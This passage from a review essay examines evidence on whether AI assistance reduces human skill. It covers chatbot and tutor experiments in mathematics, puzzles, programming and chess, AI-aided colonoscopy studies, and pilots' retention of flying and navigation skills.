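In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for people who had not used it. The non-users also scored 12 percentage points higher than the control group, although neither group had any help, which is a reason to be careful with the other two figures. People who turn down available answers are probably more skilled or more motivated than average, even though scores on the easy problems did not differ significantly.

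The deficit more likely reflects a missed warm-up than the loss of fraction skills the participants had learned years earlier. The control group had just worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many in the chatbot group had copied answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that unaided work feels more laborious to people who have just watched a machine do the same task in seconds, which would reduce their effort rather than their ability. They tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

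The reading questions come slightly closer to testing error detection. In one, an analyst models the first year of a new bus lane and concludes that it will leave most commuters worse off, while two economists argue that such studies stop too soon. Participants had to choose the economists' likely reply, but the criticism was already in the text, so participants only had to recognize it.

### Paying for help with a puzzle

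People who ask for a lot of help differ from people who ask for little, so *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) randomized how many points participants lost for each request. The 124 participants, all American graduates, worked out the order of six objects from five clues. They solved puzzles alone, then had a 20-minute phase in which some of them could request help, then solved more puzzles alone. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

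People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, while people with expensive help asked 3.3 times. The evidence for this difference was weak (p < .10 on a one-sided test), so the experiment did not vary AI use as reliably as intended.

On the final unaided puzzles, the three groups were about equally accurate (p = .91). People who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had received expensive help and 92 for those who had received none. All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute than they had at the start, but the cheap-help group improved the least. The randomized comparison suggests that cheap help slowed learning somewhat, with no sign that anyone became worse than before.

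Wu and colleagues also report that people who requested help did worse afterwards than people who did not. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between types of chatbot user in the fraction experiment, because people chose their own group, and 33 of the 82 who could buy help chose not to. After the researchers adjusted for starting ability, the number of requests did not predict improvement, but the share of time a person spent thinking before asking did. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end, though people also chose how long to think.

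*Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny et al., 2024) found that AI help improved players' performance in a computer game while they had it and did not reduce their skill afterwards. The game required a running series of decisions, and the help came at different stages. Players may have to keep making decisions even with help, whereas someone who receives the answer to a fraction problem can stop thinking about it.

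### An hour with an unfamiliar programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on error detection among the removal experiments. Its participants were 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution.

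Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested their ability to understand concepts, read code, and debug (find and diagnose errors). According to Anthropic, which ran the fellowship program behind the study, participants who had used AI averaged 50%, and those who had not averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is substantial by either figure (d = 0.74, p = .01), and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

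The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group, the order could be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that the programmers with AI got less practice at diagnosing errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some of those errors were specific to Trio, such as a warning that the program had never waited for one of its tasks to finish, and fixing them required understanding how the library worked.

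The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly checking or fixing their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asking questions at first, then handing over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Handing over all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Asking only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asking for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
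| Having it write code, then asking about that code | 2 | 86% |

The programmers who scored lowest used the assistant as the shop manager did, to ask whether their own work was sound. One programmer's request began, "Does that look right?" But the group had only four people, and nobody was assigned to it at random, so the low scores may only show that programmers who were already struggling asked for more checks. The three better groups together scored about as well as people without AI, so their ways of using the assistant seem to have avoided the harm without adding much benefit.

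None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand, so the result shows a failure to learn, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) says is called "never-skilling" in medical education. The programmers may have kept all their debugging skills in ordinary Python.

In the study's first pilot, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record people's screens. Longer trials could have the same problem, which makes the two groups more alike and a real effect look smaller.

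All of these tests came within about an hour of the help. ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch* reports an experiment by Barcaui with a longer interval. He gave 120 university students an assignment about artificial intelligence and let half of them use ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85. Any habit from that one assignment should have faded by then, so the ChatGPT users probably scored lower because they had retained less. However, the test measured only what students remembered and did not check whether they could spot a faulty claim.

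### A tutor that gives hints

The best evidence that the design of an assistant matters comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) reports an experiment from the autumn of 2023, in which nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced, then took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice with their books and notes, with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor based on the same model.

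The open chatbot had instructions to help with the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully. The tutor had much longer ones, which set out a procedure:

- Ask students to show their work and say where they are stuck, and give no help until they do.
- Point out any mistake and explain why it is wrong.
- Start with as little information as possible, and add more only if the student still struggles.
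- Never give the full solution, even if the student tries to override the rules.
- Say whether a proposed answer is correct. If a student produces the right answer without guidance, ask for an explanation.

Teachers at the school also supplied a correct solution to each problem, with a list of likely mistakes and how to respond to them. One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, the tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, the tutor was to warn them that they could not read the slope off the equation in that form.

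| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

In relative terms, the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% but left exam scores where they would have been without AI. Students misjudged the effects of both tools. Those who used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

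Unlike the open chatbot, the tutor both withheld answers and had correct ones to work from. When the researchers asked the open chatbot for the answer to each problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. It might have harmed students by teaching them bad mathematics or by doing their practice for them. These possible harms closely resemble the two ways users could lose error detection, through false confirmation and lost practice.

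Bastani and colleagues could partly separate the harm done by bad explanations from the harm done by relying on the chatbot, because each exam question had a similar practice problem. If bad explanations had misled students, the damage should have been greatest on the exam questions whose practice problems the chatbot tended to get wrong. The chatbot's faulty reasoning sharply lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on the matching exam questions. The researchers conclude that students mostly used the chatbot as a crutch.

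Their own estimates suggest that the chatbot's errors may have contributed more to the loss than that conclusion implies. Combined with how often the chatbot made each type of error, the estimates imply that it would have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points even if it had always been right, and that its errors lowered them by another 2 points. None of these components is statistically significant by itself, so lost practice looks like the larger cause, but this has not been proven.

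The practice scores also show that students did little checking. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered these scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, as one would expect if students were copying. Students knew arithmetic fairly well, so they should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily if they had been checking.

The tutor's instructions were to encourage students and tell them they could solve the problem. It also had to correct their mistakes, so a tutor can be warm without correcting less. But teaching through hints depends on accurate feedback. If the tutor had approved whatever the student proposed, the student with the wrong slope would have done all the work and still learned the wrong method.

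### Letting the user decide when to get help

Poulidis and colleagues varied whether people could choose when to get AI help, whereas the researchers in the Turkish school decided what kind of help students could have. In their experiment, one of the longest randomized studies of AI help and learning, 216 chess club members trained at home for 12 weeks (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). About half of the players were 18 or younger, and all had at least a year of training.

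Players faced a chess engine set to their own level. Poulidis's *Research platform overview* says the app automatically alerted everyone when they reached a critical position where an optimal move existed. Players in one group could also ask it to reveal the move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports results of 30% for the players who could ask and 64% for those with only the automatic help. INSEAD Knowledge likewise reports that players with help on demand learned less than half as much.

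These chess players also knew that they were relying on the AI too much, and they used it more and more as the weeks went by. The Turkish students with the open chatbot had not realized that it was doing them any harm. Telling students like them about the harm might help, but the chess players' behavior suggests that knowing about it is often not enough to make people change.

The experiment shows that the option of seeing the answer slowed learning, but not that anyone's chess got worse. Because everyone received some AI help, it also can't show how 12 weeks with the app compares with 12 weeks without it.

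Alerts like these have a drawback as training in error detection because they leave the player to find the move but reveal that there is one to find, which nobody does in a real game. If a pricing assistant told a manager only that her plan had a flaw, she would get better at finding flaws in plans she already suspected, but perhaps no better at recognizing which plans to suspect. To preserve that part of the skill, the assistant would have to wait until she had judged the plan before commenting.

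Other designs also try to keep the user working. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial of an AI tutor that made students complete the reasoning steps themselves. They learned more than students in an active-learning class, and in less time, but they were tested immediately after the lessons. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about their own thinking, reduced how much work they passed to an assistant. This is promising, but it doesn't show that people perform better once the assistant is removed.

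### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The longest study covered 30 months, long enough to show effects that an experiment lasting one session or one semester would miss. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) analyzed records for 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they spent 30% less time on homework. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. The losses were 18% on the high school entrance exam and 24% on the college entrance exam, and they took about two years to reach their full size.

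These effects are large. A student who would have scored 70 on a monthly exam would score 56. But no researcher decided who used AI or when, so the estimates depend on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopters' scores with the change over the same months among students who have not adopted AI. If adopters fall from 70 to 58 while the others fall from 70 to 68, the method attributes 10 points of the adopters' drop to AI and 2 to whatever affected everyone, such as a harder exam.

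The method assumes that without AI, adopters' scores would have moved in parallel with everyone else's. This assumption fails if students turn to AI because they are falling behind or losing interest in school. Months of earlier exam results can show whether adopters were already slipping, but not whether something else changed when they adopted AI. For example, a student who gets a new phone might start using AI and playing games in the same week.

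The comparison also assumes that one student's adoption of AI does not affect another's scores. If students without AI copied homework their friends had produced with it, they would learn less too, and the comparison would understate the loss.

Staggered adoption also makes an effect harder to measure when it grows over time, as this one seems to. Suppose AI lowers scores by one point for every month of use, and one student adopts it in January of the first year and another in January of the second. Both lose five points over the first five months of the second year, so comparing the later adopter with the earlier one would show no effect. Comparing the later adopter with students who have not yet adopted AI gives the right answer, but there are fewer such students as AI spreads.

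The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* adds that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast. AI users who spent about as long on homework as their classmates also matched them on exams, and their earlier results had been no better than other students'. This fits the puzzle experiment's finding that time spent thinking mattered more than the number of requests. The pattern doesn't prove that rushing caused the losses, because a student who stops caring about school would both hurry through homework and do badly in exams.

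A stepped-wedge trial would avoid much of this uncertainty by randomizing the order in which classes receive the assistant. The Chinese data suggest that it might have to run for a long time. If the full effect on entrance exams takes two years to appear, a one-semester trial could find little or no loss even if a large one would appear later.

Monthly exam scores probably fell because students failed to learn the material, since such exams tend to cover recent lessons. An entrance exam covers several years of schooling, including topics a student may have mastered before using AI, so lower scores there could also partly reflect forgetting. Separating the two would require retesting students on material that earlier tests showed they knew before they adopted AI. Studies of experienced professionals, such as colonoscopists who learned to find growths before computers helped them, can test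 more directly for lost skill.

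## Colonoscopy before, during and after computer-aided detection

In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then pulls it back slowly while searching the bowel wall for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor removes them. Computer-aided detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

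The software marks its own findings and doesn't respond to the doctor's opinions, so studies of it can test for lost practice or reduced attention, but not for false confirmation.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It resembles a hit rate, but nobody can calculate a true hit rate or d′ from it because the number of missed adenomas is unknown. It also depends on how many patients have adenomas. If 40% of patients have adenomas and the doctor finds at least one in 71% of those patients, the detection rate is 28.4%. It would fall to 22.4% if the doctor found at least one in only 56% of those patients, or if the doctor still found at least one in 71% but only 31.5% of patients had adenomas.

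### Four Polish centers

The best-known study of deskilling in medicine found such a fall, from 28.4% to 22.4%. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors who had begun using it still had days without it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

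Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before centers introduced computer-aided detection with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

| Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
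| Afterwards, aid off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, aid on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points after the aid arrived (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). This is the odds of finding an adenoma unaided after the aid arrived divided by the odds before, so 1 would mean no change.

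The last row of the table is harder to explain, because the doctors did worse with the aid than before they had it. In a randomized trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. The doctors may have been searching less carefully with or without the aid, so that the aid made up for only part of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

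Budzyń and colleagues favor the first explanation. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because exposure to the aid had already worsened the unaided examinations used for comparison. That can't be the whole reason for the benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared American veterans' hospitals that received the software with those that did not. Detection rose by 4.2 points in the first group and fell by 0.7 points in the second, where the study had supplied no aid that could have weakened anyone's skills.

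### Did the patients change?

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the centers introduced the detection aid. The centers used the spare capacity to examine more patients who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, many of them from waiting lists. These diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by tiring or rushing the doctors. But the workload figures leave out screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than those figures did.

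The change in patients is a more serious problem. People who came off a waiting list in January may have differed from those examined in October. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that differences between the groups probably remained even after the statistical adjustment. She adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether every patient examined without AI in the later period had been randomly assigned to that group. The season also changed, from mostly autumn in the earlier period to mostly winter in the later one.

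Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group contained more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%). Men have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised detection. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. Neither difference explains the fall, because detection dropped by 7 to 8 points in each of three subgroups (younger women, older women and younger men).

Unrecorded differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. It isn't obvious whether a change in reasons would raise or lower the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 20.3% of patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, and in 26.5% of everyone else.

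Among patients with at least one adenoma found, the average number found was 1.91 before the aid arrived and 1.92 afterwards. Doctors who overlook more adenomas should usually find fewer in each patient who has several, which would lower this average. If fewer patients have adenomas in the first place, the average need not change. The result is therefore weak evidence for a change in the patients rather than in the doctors, because the margin of error of about 0.35 is too wide to rule out a modest fall.

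Detection fell most at the two centers where it had been highest, and at one of them it dropped 12.1 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a center that did well partly by luck does less well next time. That could explain why some centers fell further than others, but it is a poor explanation for why all four fell, since nobody had chosen them for their high rates.

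### Lost skill or lost attention

Three months is little time to lose a skill built up over decades. Osmani asked whether the doctors had instead changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time didn't cause the fall, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. The same reasoning makes it less likely that the aid had eroded their ability.

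In the periods compared, each doctor performed an average of 42 unaided diagnostic examinations before the aid arrived, and 34 unaided and 39 aided ones afterwards. The drop in unaided examinations is too small for lost practice to be a convincing explanation.

Reduced attention is more plausible. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, told Michigan Public (2025) that "we are subconsciously waiting for the green box to come out." An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection aid was on. That supports his account of aided examinations, but it doesn't show that the habit persists without the aid. The time doctors spent withdrawing the tube might have helped show whether it does, because a less careful search is often quicker, but the study had no data on this, as Zhou notes.

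van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may redirect their attention rather than lose it. A doctor who expects help with spotting polyps might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall and on judging which growths matter. The detection rate could then fall without much harm to patients. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after the aid arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062 per examination). But these are so rare that the data can't exclude a fall of nearly half.

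In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating. They call for trials to test whether the effect is real, with careful attention to control conditions and changes over time.

### Taking the aid away in Norway

In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without computer-aided detection, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven doctors were inexperienced, meaning they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more.

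The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. Unlike the adenoma detection rate, this measure requires no laboratory results, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size. A doctor who starts recording 4 mm polyps as 5 mm will score higher without finding more polyps.

| Phase | Inexperienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
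| Before the aid | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With the aid | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors detected more with the aid on, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for patients and doctors. The aid made no significant difference to the experienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level, with odds ratios of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the inexperienced doctors and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues had expected both groups to improve and to keep the improvement after losing the aid.

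### A rise without better doctors

The inexperienced group's raw rate was more than 4 points higher after computer-aided detection was removed than at the start, but its odds ratio was almost exactly 1. The two results differ because the doctors with the lowest starting rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The table separates these doctors from the rest of the group.

| Inexperienced doctors | Before the aid | After its removal |
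|---|---|---|
| Three with the lowest starting rates | 74 of 299 (24.7%) | 10 of 56 (17.9%) |
| Other four | 142 of 379 (37.5%) | 163 of 420 (38.8%) |
| All seven | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

The three low-scoring doctors performed 44% of the group's examinations before the aid and 12% after its removal. If all seven doctors had kept their starting rates, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate from 31.9% to 35.8%, leaving half a point of the rise unexplained. The odds ratio of 1.03 is not distorted by this shift because the statistical model accounts for which doctor performed each examination.

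If each doctor had performed the same share of the examinations in the last phase as in the first, the group's rate would have fallen from 31.9% to about 30.1%, a less reassuring result. The 30.1% figure depends heavily on the three doctors who together performed only 56 examinations in the last phase, so it is too uncertain to show a loss.

A changing mix of patients can mislead in the same way. The odds ratios for the period after removal adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients. The inexperienced doctors' later patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down from 26%). Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with this disease, so both changes should have made detection easier. Adjusting for them would probably lower the estimate of 1.03. It is hard to say by how much, because some of the change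 in patients may reflect which doctors were still doing examinations.

### Learning in a fixed order

All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, so each was further into their career when the aid was removed. For the inexperienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase took place 17 months after the average one in the first. Ordinary training could have improved their detection over that time. If training had raised their detection rate by 5 points and use of the aid had lowered it by 5, the measured rate would not have changed.

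Pedersen and colleagues checked whether detection rose with time since a doctor's first examination in the study and found no significant effect. But the later phases also came after doctors had had more time to learn, so the data can't fully separate ordinary learning from a loss caused by the aid. A group of trainees who never had the aid would show how much learning to expect. Experienced doctors have less to learn, so their results are a better test of deskilling than trainees' results.

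In Poland, the fixed order makes it hard to separate the software's effect from that of a suspension of screening. The suspension began within weeks of the software's arrival at all four centers, so both changes were in effect for most of the later period. A stepped-wedge trial, with randomized start dates, would help to separate them. The American hospitals received their devices in a randomized rollout, but GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers had no record of which examinations used the aid. They could therefore measure the benefit of having the software available, but not how well doctors did without it.

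A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese hospital. It covered the three years after the hospital installed the software in half its examination rooms. Much like the Polish doctors, the doctors there worked both with and without the software throughout. Those who had an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% before the software arrived also improved in unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change.

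Ordinary learning over three years could also hide a loss of skill, and there are signs that the patients in the aided and unaided rooms differed. Okumura and colleagues matched 2,356 aided examinations with 2,356 unaided ones on recorded characteristics, but Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found far more cancers without the aid. They suggest that the aid distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones.

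*Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports 31 cancers without the aid and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for their detection to depend on a box on the screen, so the reply attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between patients. This is plausible, but it means the matching failed to make the two groups alike. Unrecorded changes in patients could also have affected the trend in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out that the research team included developers of the software.

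### How much the results disagree

The Polish and Norwegian results for experienced doctors may not conflict, although the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. A rough comparison of their odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, gives a p-value of about .07, so chance could explain the difference. There are also good reasons the two studies might get different results.

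| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between aided ones | After the aid had gone |
| Aided examinations per doctor | 39 | 134 |
| Measure | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection, experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the aid. Among their experienced doctors, the average examination after the aid was removed came about four months later than the average examination with it, so a lapse in attention lasting only a few weeks would have had little influence on the result. A loss of skill should last longer and get worse with more use, yet the Norwegian doctors had used the aid more than three times as often as the Polish doctors had in the period Budzyń and colleagues analyzed.

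The measures might also explain the difference. Detection software mostly helps doctors find small growths, so they might stop looking for those. If the Polish doctors were missing adenomas of 3 or 4 mm, the Norwegian measure would not have registered a similar loss. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, but it would also fit a change in patients.

Pedersen and colleagues' results don't rule out a moderate lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval from 0.76 to 1.12 corresponds roughly to a range from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. A lasting fall as large as the 6 points in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 2 or 3 is well within that range. For the inexperienced doctors, the range is from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7.

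These intervals are wide partly because the study was too small for its purpose. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 examinations per phase in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives about 1,370. With the examinations they had, the chance of detecting a 5-point fall after removal was roughly 75% for the experienced doctors and 45% for the inexperienced ones. Allowing for differences between individual doctors would lower both figures.

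The interval for the Polish result excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but more examinations of the same kind would not show whether the doctors or the patients had changed. Recorded examinations could help. If doctors watched the same videos before the aid arrived, on a day without it and again months after its removal, the patients would be identical each time, and experts could count the polyps each doctor missed.

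## Pilots, reactor operators and accountants: skills with and without required practice

Most airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than the colonoscopists have. Researchers can also give every pilot the same flight in a simulator, which avoids the problem of patients differing from month to month. In the United States, pilots and nuclear reactor operators must practice their skills regularly to keep working, so studying them may show whether required practice preserves skill.

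### What pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next. Each pilot spent about five hours on the study, most of it in a simulator. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake.

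The first tests measured hand flying. Pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), then by hand with only the basic instruments. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. On arrival at the airport, pilots missed 5 of 48 altitudes in each hand-flown condition and 1 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

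Only two of the 16 pilots ever practiced flying without the flight director, so this skill had held up fairly well with little practice. Their navigation skills had not held up when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had learned in training but none still practiced.

| Task without the computer | Errors |
|---|---|
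| Tuning the radio to a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Following the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognizing the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

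The pilots still knew how to work the radio. Their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot completed the flight without any of these errors.

Casner and colleagues note a similar split in a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review that found the same difference between mental and physical skills in general. If this holds for office work, error detection would probably deteriorate without practice, because it is almost entirely mental.

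Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. The pilots must once have been competent to get their licenses, so some decline is likely, but its size is unknown. Practice may also partly explain the contrast between hand flying and navigation. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their hand flying sharp, but none did anything similar for beacon navigation.

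### Noticing a fault and following it up

The tests most relevant to error detection used three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of such faults, then made the altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator and made every airspeed reading wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the false reading into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
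|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots remarked on 47 of the 48 faults, so they could still tell that something was wrong, but they had difficulty acting on it. Five pilots did not look at the other, working altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did look also strayed.

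With the third fault, all the airspeed indicators were wrong, so pilots could not find the true speed by comparing them. All but one pilot followed the false reading until the control column shook, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

These pilots would have earned nearly full marks on a test that asked only whether something looked wrong. The shop manager could remark that December's sales look odd and still make the price cut permanent. Tests of error detection should therefore ask people what the error is and what they would do about it. They should also include cases with no error, because people in a simulator may be unusually ready to suspect a fault. Casner and colleagues did not report how often pilots questioned working instruments.

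Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three faults. With so few pilots, the study could have detected only a large benefit, but Casner and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures and leave pilots unprepared for others.

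### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They reported unrelated thoughts in 20% of answers with the autopilot on and 7% when they flew by the basic instruments alone. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76), but their hand flying was no worse.

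Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they habitually think about other things. The correlations fit this idea but don't establish it, because the researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same session. Pilots may have made mistakes because they were distracted that day, not because years of distraction had weakened their skills. The estimates are also imprecise. With 16 pilots, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

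If the idea is right, people could keep a skill while using a tool, provided they also work out their own answers. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school enforced something similar by making students show their work first. Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots can keep working alongside the automation through willpower, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

### Recent practice and total experience

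Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, used the large differences in how much pilots fly by hand to study what maintains the skill. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. Each flew an approach through cloud in a crosswind, with one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all of them had just passed their annual proficiency check.

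The pilots' total flying time ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours and did not predict any aspect of their performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month, which ranged from none to ten, held a steadier speed (the number of approaches had a correlation of −0.44 with variation in airspeed). Ebbatson concludes that recent practice matters more than a long career of hand flying.

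His evidence for that ranking is weaker than it first appears. Twelve of roughly 74 performance measures were significantly related to recent practice, compared with six for career hours in less automated aircraft. But judging by the p-values, he used one-sided tests for recent practice and stricter two-sided tests for career hours. With two-sided tests for both, five measures would be related to recent practice and six to career hours, and chance alone would produce about four in each case. The better argument for recent practice is that it was related to how steadily the aircraft flew, while career hours were related only to how pilots moved the controls.

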